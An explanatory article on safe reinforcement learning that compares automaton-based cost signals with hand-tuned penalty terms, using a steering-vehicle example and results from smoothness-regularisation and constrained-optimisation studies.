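# Automaton-based reward shaping and hand-tuned penalties in safe reinforcement learning

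## What are the two ways of putting a safety rule into the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also follow rules while it does this. For example, a robot arm must not hit the person beside it, and a car must not swerve about. A common way to teach such a rule is to lower the reward whenever the agent breaks it. The designer can write the deduction by hand, as a formula over what the agent has just done. Alternatively, the designer can describe the forbidden behaviour as a pattern, build a small machine (a finite automaton) to detect it, and lower the reward whenever the automaton does so.

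### A vehicle that steers

In a simple example, a vehicle drives down a track several lanes wide. At every step it moves forward one row, and the agent picks one of three actions: straight, left or right. Left and right also shift the vehicle one lane sideways. The agent bases its choice on the state, which here consists of the lane, the row and whatever lies on the track ahead. Some cells hold a marker worth a reward of 1, and all other cells are worth nothing. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe this loop in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook (2018). The agent receives a state and selects an action, and one step later it receives a reward and a new state. One run down the track is an episode.

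A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as a map from states to probabilities over actions, so a policy may well steer left in a given state seven times out of ten. Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

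G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the vehicle starts in lane 3, counting from the left, and the next four rows hold markers in lanes 2, 3, 2 and 3. Steering left, right, left, right collects all four. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. No other path over those rows earns as much, so an agent that learns properly will zigzag.

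The designer may not want this, perhaps because zigzagging wears out the steering. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use a rule against exactly this behaviour, which they call dithering: the agent must not move left, right, left, right in order, or the mirror image. (They pair it with a rule against over-actuation, which in its simplest form forbids four moves in a row in the same direction.) Each occurrence of the forbidden behaviour is a violation. To keep count, the designer records a cost separately from the reward. The cost is 1 on the step that completes the pattern and 0 on every other step. The simplest way to make the cost matter to learning is to subtract it:

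r′ = r − λc

The agent then trains on r′ instead of r. The penalty coefficient λ sets how much reward each unit of cost takes away. With λ = 0.5, the fourth step of the zigzag still earns 0.5, and the whole path is worth about 3.07. The best path that follows the rule is left, right, left, straight, which is worth 2.71, so the agent still takes the zigzag. With λ = 2, the zigzag is worth only 1.98, and the agent takes the path that follows the rule.

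To use the formula, the designer must decide how large λ should be and on which steps c should be 1. The second decision isn't trivial, even in this example, because the vehicle's state doesn't show whether a violation is under way.

### What a single step cannot show

Suppose that on some runs a parked cart blocks lane 2 for the first two rows, so the vehicle goes straight, straight, left. On the other runs it goes left, right, left. Both routes end in lane 2 of the third row, past any cart and with the same track ahead, so the state is the same. If the agent now steers right, it collects a marker either way, but only on the second route does it complete the forbidden sequence left, right, left, right. The same state and action must therefore have a cost of 1 on that route and 0 on the other, which is impossible for a function of the state and action alone. Adding the previous action does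 not help, since it was left on both routes. In general, the cost depends on the last three actions as well as the current one.

The state no longer has the Markov property, which requires it to include everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. Sutton and Barto stress that this property is best seen as a restriction on the state and not on the decision process, which suggests repairing the state. Lane, row and track ahead were a sufficient state before the rule was added. Once the designer subtracts a penalty for dithering, the reward depends on the route taken, which that state doesn't record. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) calls such a reward non-Markovian and defines it in general as a function of the entire history of states and actions.

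The agent's choices suffer too, because a policy that sees only the cell must behave the same way on both routes. If it steers right, it dithers whenever the left lane was open. If it never steers right, it throws away a harmless marker whenever the cart was there. If it chooses between the two at random, it makes each mistake some of the time. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) make the general point that for safety rules more complex than "never enter this state", a policy without memory may miss the required level of safety or earn less reward than it could.

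The fix is to add the missing history to the state. For the steering agent, the last three actions would be enough. With an automaton, the designer adds the automaton's current state to what the agent observes, which is called state augmentation. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* proves that, for the rewards it covers, a policy that is optimal on the environment's state and the monitor's state together is also optimal for the original, history-dependent problem, so nothing more needs to be added. Penalizing the agent at the right moment is separate from letting it observe what the penalty depends on. If the designer does only the first, the agent receives penalties at lane 2, row 3 on some runs and not on others, and nothing in its observations accounts for the difference.

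### Two ways of computing the cost

A hand-written penalty is a formula over the current state and one or a few recent actions. In an example from Sutton and Barto's chapter, a robot arm that picks up objects receives a small negative reward at each time step according to how jerky its motion is. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, uses two such penalties for a simulated arm that must reach past two pillars. The first depends only on the arm's current position. It is zero when the arm is 8 centimetres or more from a pillar and grows with the square of the shortfall below that distance, so at 4 centimetres it is a quarter of its maximum. The second is a smoothness penalty on the squared change in size between two successive actions. It deliberately ignores direction so that the arm can steer round the pillars. Under such a term, the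 steering agent could therefore keep swinging from full left to full right without penalty. A designer who wants to discourage the swinging might instead subtract 1 from the reward whenever a left directly follows a right, or a right a left. That formula penalizes the zigzag three times, but it also penalizes the harmless route of straight, straight, left, right once, because it counts every reversal, even when the agent is not dithering.

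The designer of an automaton penalty starts from the forbidden pattern. In Quint and colleagues' design, code called the translation function turns each step into a symbol, in this case left, right or straight. The automaton reads one symbol per step and moves between a finite number of internal states, and the designer attaches a penalty to the states that mark a violation. The automaton for the dithering rule is one symbol away from such a state after left, right, left, but three symbols away after straight, straight, left. A move to the right then triggers a penalty on the first route but not the second, although the vehicle is in the same cell. Goodall and Belardinelli call the sequences that the automaton must recognise "bad prefixes", meaning beginnings of a history that no continuation can put right.

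For a rule as short as this one, a designer could write a formula that checks the last four actions for the two forbidden orders and penalizes the agent at the same moments as the automaton. The methods differ more when the relevant events can be arbitrarily far in the past. An example is the rule "after passing a warning sign, do not turn left until you pass the sign that lifts the warning". Any number of steps may lie between the two signs, so no fixed window of recent actions is long enough, but an automaton only needs to be in one state between the signs and another outside them. A programmer could keep a flag for this by hand, but a flag that events switch on and off is effectively a two-state automaton.

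Both methods produce a cost c, which enters the reward through r′ = r − λc. The automaton determines when the agent incurs this cost, but not what λ should be. In the zigzag example, whether the agent obeyed the rule at all depended on whether λ was 0.5 or 2.

### A limit in place of a coefficient

There is another way to state the whole problem, in which the designer names no price. A constrained Markov decision process keeps reward and cost apart and asks for the policy π that solves

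maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected discounted return under the policy, J_c(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards, and d is a limit. There can be several costs, each with a limit of its own. As Achiam and colleagues set it out, the limits mark off a set of permitted policies, and the solution is the best policy inside that set. A policy outside it is out of the running however much reward it collects.

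In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) distinguish a coefficient, which sets a trade-off between the task and the requirement, from a limit, which states the wanted outcome in the requirement's own units. The two are easy to confuse because both are single numbers that make an agent more or less careful. For the steering agent, leaving discounting aside, the limit d = 2 means at most two violations per episode on average. The coefficient λ = 2 means that each violation subtracts as much reward as two markers add, and the resulting number of violations depends on what the agent stands to gain by them. If the designer raises the value of a marker from 1 to 5, d = 2 keeps its meaning, but λ = 2 no longer stops the dithering, because the fourth step of the zigzag now adds 5 to the reward and subtracts 2.

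Limits can also be set wrongly, for example when the designer overlooks discounting. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) warns that the limit must be on the same scale as the summed cost, and adds that many safety tasks set it as an undiscounted total per episode. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of a hundred steps, a violation on the last step counts for about 0.37, and four violations within the last twenty steps add up to less than 2. A designer who means to allow two violations per episode, but applies that limit to the discounted sum, in effect allows four if they all fall within those last twenty steps.

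The word "expected" can also mislead, because an average of 0.1 violations per episode may mean one violation in every tenth episode or ten violations in every hundredth. Goodall and Belardinelli consider the constrained formulation often inappropriate for highly safety-critical uses because it enforces safety only in expectation. A limit of exactly zero is the exception, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if the probability of a violation is zero.

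The coefficient λ and the limit d both apply to a cost that is already defined, so the designer can use either one whether that cost comes from a formula or an automaton. Quint and colleagues use their automaton costs with both. A designer who sets a limit may still use λ, because one common way to solve the constrained problem is to let training adjust λ until the cost meets d, in which case λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

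### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Both kinds of penalty are called reward shaping, a phrase with a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, shaping means adding any extra term F to the reward, so that r′ = r + F. A safety penalty is the case where F = −λc, and Quint and colleagues use the phrase in this sense when they describe subtracting λc from the reward. An added term can change which policy is best. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a football-playing agent that receives extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

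In the strict sense, shaping covers only extra terms of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it, and Φ, the potential, is a function that gives every state a score. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a term of this form leaves the best policy as it was. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, keep the word "shaping" for this kind alone, precisely because other writers apply it to arbitrary changes of the reward.

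A safety penalty is meant to change the optimal policy, which potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave unchanged. If the penalty for dithering were potential-based, the zigzag would still be the best path. Hao makes the same point about the term that keeps the arm away from the pillars. That term is a penalty that depends on the state and is not a difference of potentials, so it changes the optimal policy by construction, and Hao therefore calls it "reward augmentation" rather than "shaping". Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes shaping as training the agent on R + F while still judging it by the original reward, R. By that standard, a penalty that works looks like a failure, because the obedient vehicle scores 2.71 where the dithering one scored 3.44, even though the designer intended that loss.

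Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A penalty for dithering follows this advice if the designer actually objects to dithering. A hint that only speeds up learning belongs in a potential, where it cannot change the goal. Quint and colleagues combine the two methods. They penalise violations, which is shaping in the loose sense, and add to that penalty a potential-based term over the automaton's states. This term gives the agent a small penalty as it moves towards a violation and cancels it when the agent backs away.

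## How do hand-written penalties deal with oscillation and repeated turns?

The usual hand-written remedy for an agent that swings back and forth is a penalty on the change between one action and the next. Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, describe it as the prevailing approach for four-legged and humanoid robots that learn in simulation before they walk on real ground. To apply it to the steering example, let left be −1, straight 0 and right +1. If aₜ is the action at step t and w is the weight of the penalty (the role that λ played above), the common formulas are:

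- a fixed charge: w if aₜ is on a list of unwanted actions, otherwise 0
- the squared difference: w(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²
- the squared second difference: w(aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)²
- the squared size: w·aₜ²

A fixed penalty suits an action that is bad whenever it occurs. It does little to prevent oscillation, because turning left and turning right are each harmless on their own. A penalty on the squared difference between consecutive actions grows with the size of the jump. A penalty on the second difference compares the latest change with the one before it, so it is zero while the action changes at a steady rate. A penalty on the squared size of the action discourages strong actions in any order.

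### What a correction, a zigzag and a long turn cost

A single correction, left and then right, changes the steering from −1 to +1. The difference is 2 and its square is 4, so the penalty is 4w. The sequence left, right, left, right contains three of these changes, so its penalty is 12w. A long run of left turns contains no changes, so its penalty is zero. The table compares the formulas on some other sequences, counting only the changes within each one.

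| Steering sequence | Squared difference | Squared second difference | Squared size |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight, straight, left, right | 5w | 10w | 2w |
| left, right, left, right | 12w | 32w | 4w |
| left, left, left, left | 0 | 0 | 4w |
| left, straight, left, straight, left, straight, left | 6w | 20w | 4w |

The squared difference penalizes the zigzag heavily, which may be enough to prevent it. Suppose there is no discounting, the vehicle comes in straight, and each marker gives a reward of 1. On the open track, the zigzag collects four markers with a penalty of 13w. Left, straight, straight, right collects three with a penalty of 3w, so it has the higher return once w exceeds 0.1. When the cart blocks lane 2, the harmless route straight, straight, left, right collects three markers with a penalty of 5w. Driving straight on collects two with no penalty, so the agent stops making the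 correction once w exceeds 0.2. A weight of 0.15 therefore prevents the zigzag and keeps the correction.

The range of workable weights disappears when markers differ in value. If the markers on some open stretches are worth 3, only a weight above 0.3 stops the zigzag there, but the same weight also stops harmless corrections elsewhere for markers worth 1. The formula penalizes legitimate reversals too. An automaton can penalize only the step that completes the forbidden pattern, so its penalty can be far larger without discouraging legitimate reversals.

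Repeated turns are a worse problem because the squared-difference penalty pushes the agent towards them. The over-actuation rule forbids four lefts in a row, yet their penalty is zero, while four lefts with straight steps between them incur 6w. Adding a penalty on the squared size of each action doesn't fix this, because it adds 4w in both cases and only discourages turning in general. A designer could instead penalise the square of the sum of the last four actions. That term is 16w for four lefts and zero for the zigzag, so it complements the difference penalty, but it is already 9w for three lefts and a straight, which the rule permits.

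### Why the agent must observe its previous action

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the Markov property to the reward as well as to the next state. A difference penalty leaves the vehicle's movement as predictable as before, but makes the reward depend on the previous action. Suppose the vehicle reaches a cell by a left turn on half of its runs and by a right turn on the other half. Steering right from there incurs a penalty of 4w after a left turn and none after a right turn. An agent that observes only the cell can at best learn the average, 2w, which is wrong on every run. If its observation also includes the previous action, it can learn both penalties. A penalty on the second difference requires the previous two actions in the observation.

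In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) had a related problem when they tried to smooth a controller's output with a filter. A filter blends the current action with earlier ones, so its effect also depends on the past. In preliminary tests, training with a filter but without the relevant history could fail completely, which they attribute to the broken Markov property. Adding the history helped on simple tasks, but they couldn't get a filter with history to work on a drone.

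### Penalties in the training loss

A penalty in the reward affects the policy indirectly. The agent must happen to try smoother actions, receive a slightly better reward for them, and distinguish that difference from everything else that affects its return. Mysore and colleagues argue that smoothness can be trained directly. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to lower a number called the loss. A designer can compute from the network's outputs how much its actions vary and add the result to the loss. The training algorithm can then calculate which adjustments make the actions smoother.

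Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), maximises

J(π) − λ_T‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

where J(π) is the ordinary training objective, π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s, and s̄ₜ is the current state with a little random noise added. The temporal term, weighted by λ_T, compares the actions at consecutive states. The spatial term, weighted by λ_S, makes the policy respond alike to nearly identical states, so that sensor noise doesn't make the action jump.

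Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor against Neuroflight, an earlier controller trained with an elaborate smoothness reward. Neuroflight's best agent drew 22.87 amperes in flight, while the ten CAPS agents drew 4.86 on average. The CAPS agents followed the pilot's commands less accurately, with an error of 9.28 degrees per second against Neuroflight's 5.19, but this was still acceptable for flying. They also trained on a much simpler reward, so the CAPS loss terms may not account for the whole reduction in current.

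A loss penalty doesn't change the reward, so it doesn't require the policy to observe the previous action. But it also doesn't give the policy a memory, and it works only for rules that a designer can express through the policy's outputs. Mysore and colleagues accept that other kinds of behaviour may still need a carefully designed reward. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer a loss penalty for smoothness, citing earlier work which found that reward penalties can increase oscillation when the task's own rewards are sparse.

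*L2C2* (2022) warns that too strong a temporal penalty in the loss may prevent the agent from learning the best policy, because the penalty links each state to the next along the whole run and so holds the policy close to one constant action. For example, the vehicle would incur no temporal penalty if it always steered left.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce this risk by penalising the second difference. The first difference is the same size whether a steering wheel turns steadily by 0.1 per step or wobbles by 0.1 in alternate directions, but the second difference is zero for the steady turn and 0.2 for the wobble. They also scale the penalty by the net movement over the two steps, so that a wobble counts for more when it produces little net movement. When an agent had to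 follow a cosine wave, it scored −16.6 without a penalty, −20.7 with CAPS and −14.2 with their method (closer to zero is better). CAPS produced the smallest action changes of the three, but it flattened movements the task required.

The action-Jacobian penalty of Xie and colleagues targets the policy's sensitivity to the state. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives ∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ, which measure how much each part of the action changes with a small change in each part of the state. Adding the sum of their squares to the loss discourages large movements in response to tiny disturbances. The penalty does not directly limit how fast actions change over time, so they can still change quickly if the state must do so.

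### Smoothness against task performance

Xie and colleagues compared the squared-difference reward penalty with the Jacobian penalty on a simulated humanoid that learned to imitate walking, a backflip and a table-tennis footwork drill. The imitation reward was at most 1 per step. They tested three weights for the squared-difference penalty and one for the Jacobian penalty. The table shows the percentage of the action signal's energy above 10 hertz, averaged over three training runs. Humans have little control over their movements above that frequency.

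| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Reward penalty, weight 0.01 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Reward penalty, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reward penalty, weight 1 | 1.5 | learning failed | 0.5 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, linear policy network | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

A penalty weight of 1 slowed the learning of walking and footwork but eventually led to better imitation. It made learning fail on the backflip. Exploration may be part of the reason. Training adds random noise with a variance of 0.01 to each of the 28 joint commands, and that noise alone produces an average squared difference of 0.56 per step. A policy early in training that earns less than this for imitation loses reward on every step it stays upright.

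The Jacobian penalty worked on all three motions without retuning, though it did not always produce the smoothest motion. With an ordinary network, it needed almost twice as many training rounds as the other methods, and each round took about 1.5 times as long. Xie and colleagues removed most of this extra training time by using a network that outputs a matrix, which multiplies the state to give the action. This matrix is the Jacobian, so the penalty takes almost no computation. On the backflip, however, this version left three times as much high-frequency energy as a reward penalty of weight 0.1.

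Most of the other experiments use a smoothness score from Mysore and colleagues, which multiplies the strength of each frequency in the action signal by that frequency and averages the results. Lower scores mean smoother actions. A constant action scores zero, so a vehicle that only ever turned left would be rated perfectly smooth. The penalties also fail to detect this behavior.

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) introduced a loss penalty called ASAP. An extra output of the policy network learns to predict the policy's next action from the previous state. The loss pulls the actual action towards this prediction, and a second-difference term from Lee and colleagues discourages zigzags. On six simulated control tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by an average of 43.3% with the PPO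 training algorithm and 27.9% with SAC.

With PPO, the return on the two-legged Walker rose from 2,654 to 3,128. On Hopper, a robot that hops on one leg, the smoothness score fell by 89.5% (lower is smoother), but the return also fell, from 2,902 to 2,691. Kwak and Hwang suspect too much smoothing when the robot needs to change its actions quickly. The evidence for a real loss is weak, because returns on Hopper had a standard deviation of around 1,000. When Ahn and colleagues retrained both versions, ASAP scored slightly higher, at 2,780 against 2,658. The risk is clearer in a task where a robot arm lifts a cube. The average return barely changed, but its standard deviation doubled, and Kwak and Hwang think the penalty restricted exploration so much that some runs never learned the task properly.

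CATS, the method of Ahn and colleagues, tackles that problem by raising the penalty gradually. At step k of a training run of K steps, the loss is

L = L_RL + (k/K)·λ·L_T

where L_RL is the ordinary loss and L_T is the average squared difference between the actions at consecutive states. The agent first learns what earns reward and then learns to do it smoothly. CATS has no spatial term. Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal term partly replaces it: if two states can lead to the same next state, the term pulls both of their actions towards the action taken there, and so towards each other.

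To isolate the effect of the ramp, they also trained agents with a constant penalty, either at the full final weight or at half of it, which equals the ramp's average. These are the results for Ant, a four-legged robot, trained with SAC:

| Penalty schedule | Return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| Constant, full weight | 2,572 | 0.290 |
| Constant, half weight | 3,129 | 0.532 |
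| Ramp from zero to full weight | 4,251 | 0.557 |

The ramp gave a higher return than both constant schedules in five of the six combinations of task and algorithm. Across five tasks and both algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63.2% on average, and on Ant, Hopper and Walker it was the only method tested that never reduced the mean return. The comparison with rival methods somewhat favours CATS, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS for these experiments but ran most of the other methods, including ASAP, with settings from the ASAP study.

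They also transferred policies to a real robot arm, which had to hold its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. It succeeded on 8.3% of 36 targets without a penalty, 50% with CAPS and 72.2% with CATS. Smoothing helped because the unpenalised policy oscillated too much to stay near the target. When the arm only had to put down a cube, it succeeded in four of ten attempts without a penalty, six with CAPS and five with CATS. These results are too close to rank the methods.

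*POISE* (2026) instead applies the penalty to the critic, a second network that estimates the return of each action. Training steers the policy towards the actions the critic rates highest, so if the highest-rated action changes abruptly as the state changes, the policy's action tends to do the same. The penalty therefore discourages large shifts in the highest-rated action, especially where the critic estimates that keeping the old action would greatly reduce the return. With the algorithm TD3, this lowered the smoothness score by a factor of 5.9 on average over six tasks, compared with 2.2 for the best competing method.

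The return rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper. All four rival methods, including CAPS and ASAP, also had a lower mean return on Hopper than the agent without a penalty. The experimenters chose the penalty weight for each task based on results from the test runs. *POISE* reports that, with one weight fixed beforehand, the return on Hopper was about a quarter below that of the unpenalised agent. So the effect of smoothing on return depends on the algorithm as well as the task, and smoothing is most likely to interfere with the quick corrections that Hopper makes.

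### A smoothness reward for a lunar robot

Designers still put smoothness terms in the reward. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk over lunar terrain and bring the gripper on its arm to a given position. They reward small changes instead of penalising large ones. Each joint contributes a bonus proportional to

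exp(−|aₜ − aₜ₋₁| / σ)

where σ sets how quickly the bonus shrinks. The bonus is largest when the command stays the same and never falls below zero. The robot's observation includes the 18 joint commands of the previous step, so the agent can tell what the next command will earn.

The reward terms are positive because of how the robot learns its safety limits. When it breaks one, training multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the severity of the breach. Suppose the task reward is 1 and a smoothness penalty subtracts 2, for a total of −1. A breach with δ = 0.25 raises the total to −0.75, and a breach of an absolute limit, with δ = 1, raises it to zero, so the robot would gain by breaking the limit. If every term is positive, a breach can only reduce the reward. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues note that jerky movements tend to accompany breaches, so a smoothness penalty would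 often be reduced when the robot was moving jerkily.

In the steering example with σ = 1, the bonus is 1 for an unchanged action, 0.37 for a change from straight to left and 0.14 for a swing from left to right. A full reversal therefore reduces the bonus by only 1.4 times as much as a change half that size, whereas the squared-difference penalty is four times as large. A long run of left turns still receives the full bonus at every step, even though each one moves the vehicle another lane to the left. This matters less for the robot, because its actions are target positions for the joints, so repeating one holds a pose.

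The smoothness bonus does not stop the robot from holding a bad pose, and Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues use a separate limit on how far each leg joint may stray from its normal angle. The robot exceeded the permitted range 6.45% of the time with that limit in place, and 52.91% of the time when they trained it without the limit but kept the smoothness bonus.

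## Why is the size of a penalty hard to choose?

Designers usually find a penalty's coefficient by trial and error. A poor value can stop an agent from learning its task, as happened when Xie and colleagues tried to train an agent to do a backflip. Experimenters who use automata still try several coefficients, so an automaton does not remove the problem.

### An exchange rate instead of a limit

A penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between reward and violations, not how often the agent breaks the rule, so there may be no value that produces the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose the steering agent's designer would accept dithering on at most a quarter of the stretches where it collects more markers. Without discounting, the zigzag collects four markers with one violation, and the best path that follows the rule collects three. The best policy within the limit steers left, right, left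 and then, on the last step, right with probability 0.25 and straight otherwise, which collects 3.25 markers with 0.25 violations on average.

No penalty coefficient λ makes the agent settle on this policy. The zigzag is worth 4 − λ, so the agent always takes it if λ is below 1 and never does if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, both paths and every random mixture of them are worth 3, so nothing leads the agent to the mixture that the designer wants.

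Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which even a tie does not help. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 so that cos x is as small as possible while sin x stays at or below a limit, here 0.5. As x grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best choice is the largest permitted x. This is π/6, or about 0.52, where the cosine is 0.87. A designer who uses a coefficient instead of a limit minimises

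cos x + c·sin x

This function is concave over the whole interval, meaning that its graph bends downwards, so its minimum is at one of the two ends. Its value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which easily satisfies the limit but makes the cosine as large as possible, so no value of c leads to π/6. In general, a fixed coefficient can reach only solutions on the outer, convex edge of the trade-off between task and requirement.

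Even when a suitable coefficient exists, the designer still has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. They started with two extreme coefficients, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale until the result was within one percentage point of the target.

| Training run | Coefficient | Weights active |
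|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search for a coefficient took seven complete training runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all of them, so on this easy task a poor coefficient wasted computing time but did little other harm.

The harm was greater in a second experiment, where a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 coefficients tried between 0 and 100 came close to the target. A coefficient of 1 produced an average probability of 54%. The next value, 2.15, produced 75% but reduced accuracy to 74%, although 84% accuracy was possible at the 70% target. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable value between those two.

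### Small changes with large effects

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues observed a similar jump in a task called Ant-Circle. A simulated four-legged robot, the ant, earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the ant maximised its reward and incurred a very high cost. With a coefficient of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. The only other value they tested was 50, so a workable coefficient may exist between 1 and 5, where a search in powers of ten would miss it.

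The failure at 5 may have to do with when the penalty takes effect. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that an agent's return grows during training while the penalty coefficient stays fixed. A large penalty can therefore outweigh all the reward an agent gets early in training, and the agent settles into avoiding cost before it has learned the task.

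This can happen to the steering agent. There are 81 possible sequences of four actions and two are forbidden, so a vehicle that steers at random completes a forbidden sequence on an average of 2 steps in 81. With λ = 5, its average penalty is about 0.12 per step. If it hits a marker worth 1 on every tenth step, its average reward is only 0.1 per step, so it would do better to drive straight and collect nothing. For a skilled driver who collected a marker on most steps, the same penalty would be small compared with the reward.

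### Coefficients that do not transfer between tasks

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether one coefficient would suit several tasks. Six simulated robots had to move while keeping their average motor torque below 25%, to make the motors last longer. The table shows torque and return for two of the fixed coefficients, for training without a penalty, and for a Lagrange multiplier, which is adjusted during training.

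| Robot | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
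| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

With a coefficient of 0.1, Ant met the limit and kept about three quarters of its return. The same coefficient left HalfCheetah with no return and did not bring Swimmer or Humanoid under the limit. Tessler and colleagues explain that agents with high returns need larger coefficients. That cannot be the whole explanation, because HalfCheetah earned more than twice as much as Ant without a penalty, yet 0.1 was far too large for it.

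A larger coefficient did not reliably reduce the cost either. With λ = 100, Humanoid used slightly more torque than with no penalty, and its return fell sharply. The penalty probably disrupted learning so badly that the robot never found a way to move with less torque.

### Why rare accidents make learning noisy

A penalty for a rare event must be large to affect which policy is best, but large, rare penalties make the return hard to estimate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, worked this out for a car that may cause an accident during a takeover manoeuvre. The car earns 1 for completing the manoeuvre, 0 for giving up and −r for an accident. If a careful policy completes 80% of manoeuvres and never crashes, and a reckless one completes 99.9% and crashes in the other 0.1%, the careful policy has the higher expected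 return only if r exceeds 199.

In general, an accident with probability p lowers the expected return by pr. For this to outweigh any possible gain in completed manoeuvres, r must exceed roughly 1/p, which is 1,000 in this case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend a value much larger than 1/p, such as 10,000. The reckless policy then loses 10 per episode on average, but any single episode loses either nothing or 10,000. The variance of the penalty is

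p(1 − p)r² = 0.001 × 0.999 × 10,000² ≈ 99,900

and its standard deviation is about 316, although everything else in the episode is worth at most 1.

Learning algorithms use batches of episodes to estimate how to change the policy. In a batch of 100 episodes, the reckless policy has a 90% chance of causing no accident, in which case the penalty has no effect. In the remaining 10% of batches, accidents lower the average return by 100 or more. The car would need about ten million episodes to estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.1. The problem gets worse as accidents become rarer, because the variance of the return is about 100/p if r is always 10/p.

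A common way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the estimate of the baseline is just as noisy. They took safety out of the reward instead. In their design, the learned policy chooses only what the car should aim for, and a separate planner picks a safe trajectory without learning.

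The argument is weaker when the agent receives some signal before the accident. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines a penalty for collisions with a reward at every step that reflects how risky the situation is. The car learned to drive safely even with the collision penalty set to zero. In that test, however, the car received no reward after a collision, so it still lost any reward it would have received later. For the steering agent, noise is a minor problem early in training, when dithering is common, but becomes a bigger one as violations become rare.

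### Tuning several penalties together

When there are several rules, each penalty coefficient must be large enough to outweigh the agent's incentive to break the corresponding rule, but it also affects the agent's incentive to break the others. Ramirez and colleagues conclude that designers must choose the coefficients together.

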